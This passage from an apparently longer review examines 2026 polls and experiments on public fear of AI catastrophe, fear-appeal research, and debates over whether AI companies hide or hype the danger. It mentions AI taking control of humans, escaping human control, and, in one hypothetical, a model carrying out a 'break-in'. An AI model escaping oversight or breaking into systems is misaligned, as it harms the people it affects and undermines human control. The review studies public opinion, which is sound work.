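Fear of nuclear weapons has outlasted the Cold War. The polling company YouGov found that 70 per cent of Americans thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre in Chicago, asked 1,133 adults in February 2026 whether the war between Russia and Ukraine had made the use of nuclear weapons more likely. Forty-nine per cent thought so. The figure was 71 per cent in March 2022, when the wording was slightly different, but Americans did not leave their cities.

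The Y2K fault is a better test of behaviour, because it had a date and people could cheaply protect themselves. Many computers stored the year as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. While Greenspan and Koskinen worried about overreaction, Gallup asked people whether they planned to store food or withdraw cash. Such plans are a poor guide to what people do, since someone who says in March that he will withdraw a lot of money may withdraw only an extra $100 in December, or forget. The Federal Reserve had about $50 billion in extra banknotes ready, and the banks did not run out.

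Some households did store food and water, but the government had advised them to prepare roughly as they would for a winter storm. Another explanation for the calm is that by December 1999 engineers had spent years on repairs and officials were reporting success. Nobody therefore learned how the public would have reacted to news that the repairs were failing.

### American opinion on AI catastrophe in autumn 2026

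AI catastrophe here means mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction caused by AI systems. In September 2026 several leaders and former employees of AI companies publicly warned of it, and pollsters soon asked Americans for their views.

The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of respondents in a poll for the news organisation Politico saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were concerned about human survival. In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 33 per cent saw a high risk of extinction. The Pulse of NH, a local news site, reprinted the ABC release, including the polling method. The table also includes a poll taken before the September warnings, from Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*.

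| Poll and date (2026) | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 28 February–2 March | 1,004 registered voters | Concern that AI will eventually take control of humans | 52 per cent extremely or very concerned |
| Politico and Public First, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17 per cent almost certain, 20 per cent significant, 26 per cent moderate |
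| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | Adults nationally | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38 per cent very concerned, 35 per cent somewhat |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 adults, from a panel recruited at random | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33 per cent high |

By any of these figures, tens of millions of American adults already take the possibility seriously. They have also heard the warnings. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69 per cent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

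A defender of the avoid-panic theory could fairly reply that people know of the danger only in general. Someone may believe that AI could end humanity without knowing what a company found when it tested its newest model last week. But this reply makes the theory much narrower. The secret would have to be a particular fact that either makes the danger seem close or is so much worse than extinction in the abstract that it would frighten people who already expect extinction.

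### Why the answers differ

The September and October polls were only weeks apart, so most of the gap between 73 and 33 per cent probably comes from the questions. "Concerned" can mean that a person thinks something is likely or that it would be terrible if it happened. An airline passenger who puts the chance of a crash at one in ten million may still call herself somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac's wording also makes it easy to agree, since almost anything "could potentially" be a threat. Calling the risk high, as the ABC question required, takes some judgement of probability.

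Words such as "likely" don't settle the matter either. YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, and the shares who thought each one at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity included these:

| Cause | At least somewhat likely |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70 per cent |
| World war | 67 per cent |
| An act of God | 62 per cent |
| AI | 44 per cent |
| A global inability to have children | 36 per cent |
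| An alien invasion | 25 per cent |

These six shares add up to 304 per cent, so the average respondent called about three of the six causes at least somewhat likely. Only one cause can end humanity, so many people must have meant something well short of "more likely than not". A quarter of Americans said this of an alien invasion, so part of the 44 per cent for AI may also reflect a readiness to agree that anything on the list could happen.

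The same caution applies to the 17 per cent in Politico's poll who chose "almost certainly". Taken literally, that figure means roughly 45 million adults expect AI to destroy humanity. Some no doubt do, but others may have chosen the strongest answer to show that they dislike AI.

Survey respondents are more likely to choose a danger when it appears on a list, because they need not think of it themselves, and less likely when they can choose only a few. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 adult citizens could pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, and 55 per cent chose nuclear war, 34 per cent climate change and 26 per cent a pandemic. An open question would probably give even lower figures for any danger that was not in that week's news.

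Lists can also create the appearance of a trend where there is none. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* (Greek, roughly "AI enters Americans' ten greatest fears for the first time") reports on Chapman University's annual survey of fears. In April 2026, 51.9 per cent of 1,221 adults were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, and 49.7 per cent that it would harm the economy. But the researchers included questions specifically about AI for the first time that year, so nobody can say whether these fears would have made the top ten in 2025.

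Even naming the technology may affect how many people say they are concerned. In another survey, YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41 per cent were concerned. When YouGov asked about AI in April 2023, 46 per cent were concerned. AI is a technology, so concern about technology in general should be at least as high as concern about AI. The surveys had different samples and dates, so the gap may mean little, but people do find a specific story easier to imagine than a category.

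More people fear AI's less extreme effects than fear extinction. In the ABC poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65 per cent a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, about twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents acting on their own, while 33 per cent worried more about the reverse. A headline about most Americans fearing AI may therefore refer to fears of unemployment or fraud.

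People are also more pessimistic about society than about themselves. In the ABC poll 57 per cent said AI was bad for society, but 50 per cent said it was good for them personally. The review *What does the public think about AI* found that people in North America and Europe generally expected AI to raise unemployment, but most did not expect to lose their own jobs in the next few years. Berlin residents similarly expected panic from others far more than from themselves.

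### How opinion has moved

Concern about AI began rising before the recent warnings. According to Pew Research Center figures cited in IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal*, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023.

Fear of extinction has not risen so steadily. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth" (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned, a total of 46 per cent. When YouGov put the same question to 1,989 adults that November, the total was 43 per cent. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36 per cent for a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024 with very similar wording. A different pollster may have run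 that survey, so the fall may be smaller than it looks.

Since 2023, concern about AI ending humanity has risen among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61 per cent and 44 per cent in September 2026. That month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

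Party leaders may have shaped these answers as much as the danger did. In the Fox News poll of early March, Republicans were more worried than the average voter that AI would take control of humans (58 per cent against 52). In the ABC poll in October, after President Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown, 24 per cent of Republicans and 40 per cent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction. The questions differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Conservatives' concern hardly changed in the YouGov series, so Trump reassuring his supporters would not fully explain the difference.

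What stands out is how little some of the figures moved in September, when people who build AI were saying on the news that it might kill everyone. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society went from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent, a change small enough to be chance. Quinnipiac found 53 per cent expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from its poll in March. Neither question was about extinction, and YouGov's figures for liberals show that opinion can shift a good deal over three years. But anyone who expected the warnings to set off a wave of public terror would have expected these numbers to jump. (Experiments, in which some people read a warning and others do not, are a better way to find out what a message does.)

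### Britain and Russia

The concern extends to Britain, where YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after the September warnings. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five Britons were not fans of the large AI firms. However, people can dislike a company without expecting it to cause a catastrophe.

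From 3 to 6 November 2026, the polling firm Russian Field and the science website Naked Science asked 1,800 Russian adults online whether fears that AI might escape human control were well founded or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ*, 18 per cent said the fears were definitely well founded and 41 per cent said they probably were. The newspaper gave the total as "more than 60 per cent", but the two figures add up to 59. Another 31 per cent thought the fears were exaggerated, and 10 per cent could not say.

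Older Russians were more worried, with 68 per cent of those over 60 calling the fears well founded, compared with 49 per cent of those under 30. In the ABC poll, younger Americans were more negative. Sixty-five per cent of those under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because young Americans who dislike AI may be thinking of their job prospects. Pollsters would have to ask the same question in both countries to find out whether the age patterns really differ.

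### Whether people suspect concealment

No poll seems to have asked directly whether AI companies or governments are hiding the dangers of AI, even though people often accuse them of it.

The nearest poll questions are about trust and motives. In a poll of American adults on 13–15 May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging the use of AI. Seventy-eight per cent said the companies wanted more power for themselves, and the same share said they wanted to replace human workers. But 71 per cent said they wanted scientific and medical advances, so many people thought the companies had both good and bad aims. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

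Someone who distrusts a company will probably find it easier to believe it is hiding something. But these answers would also fit a person who thinks the companies are openly reckless, or that they exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. A useful poll would list these three views as separate answers and ask about the government in its own question.

### What people do about it

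Americans are using AI more, which is the most direct evidence of behaviour. Ipsos (2026) asked people with some familiarity with generative AI how often they used products such as ChatGPT.

| Date | Often or sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 42 per cent | 32 per cent |
| March 2025 | 45 per cent | 29 per cent |
| November 2025 | 56 per cent | 26 per cent |
| April 2026 | 59 per cent | 17 per cent |

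The rise began before Ipsos slightly changed the wording in 2026. Much of this use is mundane. YouGov found that 48 per cent of Americans had used AI to look up an answer, and 31 per cent to amuse themselves.

People who use AI often worry more than non-users about some of its dangers and less about others. In YouGov's survey on the causes of extinction, 63 per cent of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. In Chapman's survey, 46 per cent of weekly users feared AI's effect on politics, compared with 55 per cent of people who never used it. Perhaps frequent users are more impressed by what AI might become, while people who avoid it do so because they dislike what it is already doing. Neither survey can show whether the use or the worry came first.

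Someone who thinks chatbots might help to end the world may still be consistent in using them. If she refused to ask one for a recipe, she would not noticeably reduce the danger, and avoiding chatbots would inconvenience her every day. She can reasonably want the government to restrain the companies while she keeps using their products, much as people drive to work and vote for cleaner air.

Support for restraint is broad. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

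Support for a pause depends on the alternatives offered. When Politico offered a choice between a pause and continued development, 48 per cent chose the pause and 31 per cent chose to continue. Quinnipiac gave four options, and 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, which amounts to a pause, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Many people who would accept a pause evidently prefer a milder option when one is available. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

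People can tell a pollster they support a pause without giving anything up, but voting for one means giving up something else, so someone who thinks AI is dangerous may still vote on prices or immigration. When The Argument, an American online magazine, discussed a new poll of voters, one speaker, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, worried that it would take a crisis to make the issue matter more to the public. The magazine argued that opinion can move quickly once a danger becomes real, citing the finding that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Voters who do put AI first may also have trouble knowing whom to support. In the October ABC poll, 49 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI.

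People have been more willing to act against AI when it involves physical sites such as data centres. In the same poll, 66 per cent opposed new data centres in the United States, and 72 per cent opposed one in their own community. Data centres became an issue in the 2026 midterm campaigns. But residents object to the noise as well as to what the computers might do, so this opposition is a poor measure of how many people fear a catastrophe. Groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most powerful systems, have held demonstrations since 2023. Few pollsters ask whether people have taken part in one.

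Opposing a data centre, supporting a safety law and distrusting a chief executive are ordinary politics, even when people are frightened. They aren't panic, because they don't involve fleeing or protecting oneself at others' expense. If these fears have a large effect, it may well be on policy. IPS Journal compares AI with nuclear power, which Germany abandoned after the Fukushima accident amid widespread public opposition. A company may fear such an outcome more than public panic.

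The absence of panic over AI is only weak evidence that people would take every warning calmly. Quarantelli's conditions for panic are a sudden threat and an escape route that is closing. An AI catastrophe, as most people imagine it, meets neither condition, because it has no date or direction and there is nowhere to run. But if people were warned that an AI system had just disabled their city's water supply, they might well drive off or clear the shops of bottled water. Research on floods, fires and false missile alerts would be a better guide to their behaviour than the current lack of panic over AI.

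## What frightening messages do to opinion and behaviour

Experiments can show the effect of a frightening message more directly than polls can. Psychologists have tested warnings about smoking, driving and disease for decades, and researchers have more recently tested warnings about AI.

### Witte's model

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. In 1953 the psychologists Janis and Feshbach described three ways people defend themselves against such messages. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, some avoid thinking about the subject, some become hostile to whoever delivered the message, and some forget the message or play down the danger.

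In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte published an influential model of why the same message makes some people act but not others. According to *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat*, people in this model first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems trivial or remote, they ignore it. If it seems serious, they become frightened and consider efficacy, which is whether the recommended action works and whether they can take it.

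How people respond to a frightening message depends on whether they feel able to do something about the threat. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* distinguishes danger control, in which people take the protective step, from fear control, in which they resist the message. People who feel threatened but helpless may deny the message or avoid it, according to *From Emotion to Expression* (2026).

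Suppose tenants receive a leaflet warning that old boilers like theirs can leak a gas that kills people in their sleep. If it adds that a cheap alarm from the hardware shop will wake them in time, many will buy one. If it doesn't mention alarms, and the landlord refuses to replace the boiler, a tenant can do little about the gas, but he may ease his fear by deciding that the leaflet exaggerates and throwing it away.

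In Witte's model, fear motivates people but does not determine what they do. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* quotes the psychologists Schwarz and Clore, who wrote that fear alone does not predict "whether people will sell their stocks, listen to the weather report, or start running". The avoid-panic theory predicts that frightened people will run, but Witte's model suggests that officials should worry more about the tenant who throws the leaflet away.

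### What the health experiments found

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a less frightening one or none. The researchers averaged the effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and expressed the result as

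d = (average of the frightened group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

A positive d means the message moved people towards its advice. The overall d was 0.29, which is fairly small. If one person is picked at random from each group, the one who saw the frightening message will be closer to its advice about 58 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. The last column of the table gives this percentage for each result, assuming answers in both groups follow a bell curve.

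| Comparison | Samples | d | Frightened person closer to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 248 | 0.29 | 58 per cent |
| With an efficacy statement | 92 | 0.43 | 62 per cent |
| Without one | 154 | 0.21 | 56 per cent |
| Advice to do something once | 82 | 0.43 | 62 per cent |
| Advice to do something repeatedly | 166 | 0.21 | 56 per cent |
| Very frightening against moderately frightening | 21 | −0.05 | 49 per cent |

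Frightening messages had about twice the effect when they included an efficacy statement, which tells people that the recommended action works or that they can manage it. In one of the larger studies, by Wong and Cappella, a frightening message without an efficacy statement had almost no effect on people's intentions (d = −0.01), while one with a statement had a large effect (d = 0.81). Making a moderately frightening message more frightening made no clear difference.

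On average, frightening people without offering a remedy did not backfire, as some theorists had predicted it would. Tannenbaum and colleagues wrote that they had found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire, but that conclusion is about averages over groups of studies, and individual results varied a great deal. A particular message can still backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

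Kok and colleagues, by contrast, think fear appeals work only in very rare cases, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. The question is hard to settle partly because asking people what they intend is much easier than finding out what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured behaviour. In that study, people were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccination when the information they saw included a fear appeal.

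### When individuals cannot avert the danger

About four-fifths of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed concerned health, and only 13 concerned the environment or society. The effect in those 13 was 0.24, but the margin of error ran from almost zero to 0.45. More than half of all the samples were made up of university students.

The larger problem in applying these results to AI is that people may have no effective way to reduce the threat. A smoker who reads about lung cancer can stop smoking, and she knows that stopping helps even if the leaflet doesn't say so. The messages "without efficacy statements" therefore mostly reached people who already had a remedy, and their effect of 0.21 does not show how people respond when they have none.

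An ordinary person can respond to a warning about AI catastrophe by signing a petition, writing to a legislator or voting. She may be sure that she can do these things but doubt that they will make any difference. Witte's model predicts that a strong warning could then lead to denial or avoidance. Fear appeals worked better for single actions in the health studies, but this may not apply to signing a petition, because the actions studied included getting vaccinated, which protects a person whatever anyone else does.

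In an experiment with American parents, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested messages about climate change that a language model had written as letters from the future. The letters stirred emotion but did not make the parents more likely to engage in climate action.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with two other collective dangers. Some participants spent several minutes writing a story, with an AI system's help, about their own lives after cuts to science funding or a cyberattack on satellites. Others read an expert's story on the same subject. Writing made both dangers feel closer than reading did, by nearly the same amount (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). But making a danger feel close is evidently not enough to change what people want done about it, since support for protective policies rose by 0.54 standard deviations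 for satellites and only 0.16 for science funding. In the funding experiment, people who already knew something about the subject hardly changed their views on policy.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics of warnings about AI catastrophe fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

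The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with opening lines on one topic: AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. The fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in content but not style.

The headlines about extinction did make readers more worried about an AI catastrophe. On a five-point scale, they rated AI's capability to cause one 0.28 points higher than the control group did in February and 0.25 points higher in June. The average would rise by 0.25 if one reader in four moved up one point and the rest did not move.

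The next table shows what the same headlines did to readers' judgements of present harms. A minus sign is what the critics would expect.

| Judgement of present harms | First experiment to ask | Repeated in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four will look significant by chance, so they applied a correction. Only the first figure in the table, +0.18, was still clearly significant afterwards. The fall of 0.42 in perceived impact just missed significance. It would have been the best evidence for distraction, but it disappeared in the larger June experiment. Participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

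This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make individuals care less about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose among dangers, whereas a reader can rate them all as more serious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. Hoes herself claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones (University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*).

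### Longer warnings

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used stronger material than five headlines. They gave Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. One passage compared the possible power of AI with that of nuclear weapons. The analysis covered 97 people, who answered questions before and after reading.

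Afterwards they saw AI's effect on society as less positive and were less confident that testing could make AI systems safe. Surprisingly, given what they had read, their views on whether humans might lose control of AI did not clearly change, though a sample of 97 can easily miss a modest change.

The result on safety testing is less reliable than the result on AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and everybody answered them in the same order, so the second set may have led to more doubtful answers even without the reading. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times.

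The other 718 participants read neutral articles about AI. Half of the articles used language suggesting that AI systems think and decide as people do, and half avoided it. The wording made almost no difference to readers' opinions, so the content of a message may matter more than such details.

### The Harvard event

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky about human extinction from AI. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 and took questions for 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 of the roughly 180 attendees, who completed a survey both before and after the event. The survey asked how likely AI was to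 cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe if companies went largely unimpeded.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Middle (median) estimate of the risk | 40–60 per cent | 60–80 per cent |
| Average estimate | 50.5 per cent | 56.9 per cent |
| Average confidence in the estimate (1 to 5) | 2.72 | 3.02 |
| Agreed that the risk should be a global priority | 93 per cent | 96 per cent |
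| Strongly agreed | 73 per cent | 85 per cent |

Kestin and Soares describe the first row as a rise from 50 to 70 per cent, taking the midpoint of each range. That makes the change sound larger than it was. Respondents chose from seven ranges, so the median can move by a whole range when only a few people change their answers. The average rose by only about six points, and 54 of the 89 respondents chose the same range both times. Of the other 35, 29 chose a higher range the second time and 6 chose a lower one.

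People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Newcomers' confidence also rose the most, by 0.80 points on the five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity. It could also be a drawback, because an hour with a persuasive advocate can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

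This audience was far from typical, since it had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title and 93 per cent already agreed that AI risk should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40 per cent agreed with the same statement. Forty people answered only the first survey. If those who disliked the talk were more likely to skip the second, the change would look bigger than it was.

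The study also had no control group. Some people change their answers when asked the same question twice, and some may have felt they ought to agree with a speaker they had just applauded, even anonymously. Sending half of the volunteers to a lecture on another subject would have shown how much of the change came from this lecture. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the study. They acknowledge most of these limits, and the survey is still useful evidence that an hour of argument can change some newcomers' opinions, at least immediately afterwards.

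### Which warnings people find compelling

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 short warnings about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four and chose the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

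The forced choices in the test rank the messages but don't measure how persuasive each one is, so even the lowest-ranked message may still persuade some readers. Nobody had to sign or send anything, so the test didn't measure whether the messages led to action. Each theme had only three messages, and a single line about an AI therapist pulled down the whole score for mental health. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, so they have a practical interest in finding out what works but also a strategy to defend.

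Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that existential risk did poorly partly because losing a job is easier to imagine than an AI takeover. Low efficacy may contribute too, since a worried parent can take away a child's phone but can't do much about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that people avoid reminders of death, but this explanation is weaker and has little support in the health research. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions based on the same theory and found support for none of them. Messages that mentioned death worked about as well as others.

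None of these experiments compared an alarming account of AI catastrophe, a measured one and one that ended in a remedy. The health research suggests that the third would do best if readers believed the remedy would work. A good test would randomly assign readers to the three versions, ask whether they thought the remedy would work, and count how many later wrote to a legislator.

### Anxiety, fatalism and trust

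The AI experiments are much better evidence about opinion than about distress. Neither Hou and colleagues nor Kestin and Soares measured anxiety. Hoes and Gilardi asked about feelings towards AI in their May experiment, but their article is about judgements of risk. These studies therefore don't rule out the possibility that such warnings keep people awake at night. The traumatic stress that followed Hawaii's false missile alert is a poor guide to the effects of AI warnings, because people there thought a missile was about to hit them.

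Fatalism is easy to mistake for successful persuasion because a fatalist, unlike someone who denies the danger, accepts the message and then gives up. If a listener at Harvard had raised her estimate to 90 per cent because she had decided that nothing could stop AI, she would have counted as persuaded in the survey. The answers on priority are some evidence against this, because people who thought nothing could be done about the risk would have had little reason to call it a global priority. Researchers could settle the matter by asking whether anything people do now can still reduce the risk.

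The clearest sign of lower trust is the fall in confidence in safety testing that Hou and colleagues measured. This fall is harmful if the tests are sound, because the articles have then misled readers. But if the tests miss serious dangers, readers who trust them less have become better informed.

Researchers have measured the effects of AI warnings only in the same sitting, often minutes after people finished reading. An opinion may fade by the following week, or grow stronger as people talk about it. In the health research, about four-fifths of the samples also gave their answers on the same day, but the effects were no smaller in the 27 samples that researchers followed for more than two weeks. That may not hold for AI warnings, because a person who has stopped smoking is reminded of the reason whenever she wants a cigarette, while someone who has read an article about AI may not think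 of it again for months.

Experiments also ensure that participants pay attention. Hou and colleagues tested participants' reading comprehension and excluded those who did badly. Outside experiments, people can skip the article or read a rebuttal right afterwards, and many have heard the warning before. This may be why a few pages can change answers in an experiment, while weeks of news coverage in September 2026 barely moved some polls.

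## Whether AI companies and governments hide or exaggerate the danger

Most of the warnings that filled the news in September 2026 came from people who build AI. Some listeners took this as proof that the companies had been hiding the danger, while others thought the companies were exaggerating it to sell products and shares. Others accepted that there might be a danger but objected to how people talked about it. One company could deserve all three complaints if, for instance, it boasted about how dangerous its next model would be but kept quiet about a break-in by its last one.

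### Whether companies play the danger down

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons on X. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030 or so. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), put the audience for his posts at 100 million people. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes his claim that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", and that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

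Two of his former colleagues, who were still working at Anthropic, agreed publicly that AI developers hold this belief. Evan Hubinger, who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, though he thought the risk from present models was low. (KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* wrongly reported his figure as under 10 per cent.) Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising AI systems, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

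If Coxon is right, executives have been understating what they believe, which counts as withholding. But he said they do it to sound sensible, which would mean they fear ridicule more than panic. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) had already urged people in January to avoid "doomerism", because sensational talk about AI in 2023 and 2024 had been bound to provoke a backlash. The essay set out to map the risks, so he was recommending a tone, not secrecy. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the AI companies themselves were in "full panic" that September, partly because the public dislikes AI and despises data centres.

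In an interview that CBS broadcast on 13 September, Amodei said that "for too long the industry lied to people" about the risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Infobae's *Durante demasiado tiempo la industria le mintió a la gente* (2026) adds that he said too much of the industry had tried to present AI as positively as possible, but Anthropic never had. Neither account names a company that lied or gives an example of a lie. Amodei has an obvious interest in accusing his competitors and exempting his own firm, especially with a share sale coming. The motive he described is also an ordinary commercial one, since a company may present its product in the best light whether or not it expects anyone to panic.

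The general danger was already public. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book about it in 2014 and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. KSL reports that nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter in July asking the US government for regulation. Anthropic replied to Coxon that it had always been transparent about "unprecedented risks", and Hubinger noted that the company's published risk report discusses the concern. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*.

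The companies could still be hiding how worried their senior people are and what their systems do during testing. Outsiders can weigh the arguments behind an opinion without knowing who holds it, but they can't get the facts from the tests. An internal document that rated a danger much higher than the company did publicly at the time would be good proof of concealment.

Reporters have found something a little like this, though it concerns ambitions more than dangers. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, describes an Anthropic slide from several years ago that called the company's vision a "utopia ruled by god in a box". According to unnamed sources, many people at the company think humanity should one day hand some decisions to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person). Amodei, the CEO,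 denied this view and said Axios had confused AI governing the world with AI doing particular jobs.

### Whether companies play it up

A company that warns that its product might overpower humanity is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. In an essay in Mint, a writer on persuasion uses this point to argue that the warnings are hype. AI companies have spent enormous sums but cannot yet show enough customers who profit from the results, and they are about to ask the public for money. Frightening stories get more attention than hopeful ones, and a company that is first to admit the danger looks responsible, so people may also trust it to provide the remedy.

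The argument predates the share sales. In 2023, during the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud trial, New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* suggested that he and Elon Musk had kept their names in the press by warning of an AI apocalypse. Prospect argues that technology executives have long encouraged the idea that they are geniuses whose work is beyond ordinary understanding, and now believe it themselves. In its account, this leads them to sincerely assume that anything they build must be dangerous, and interviewers defer to them.

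Whether an AI company profits from raising alarm depends on how investors and lawmakers respond. Suppose, to take invented figures, that an alarming announcement raises a company's value by 5 per cent, while a strict new law would cut it by 40 per cent. The company gains only if the announcement raises the chance of such a law by less than 12.5 percentage points (5 ÷ 40). An executive who expects Congress to do nothing might therefore gain from alarm, while one who expects a ban would not. Congress had done little before September 2026, so it was reasonable to expect inaction.

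The suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that favor them became less reasonable within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, describes politicians responding to Coxon within 48 hours, some with calls to pause or ban the technology. By the weekend, CBS News was reporting proposals ranging from a mandatory "kill switch" to a ban on superintelligence. Large companies may welcome light rules that burden small competitors more, but a ban on the most advanced systems would hurt the leading companies most.

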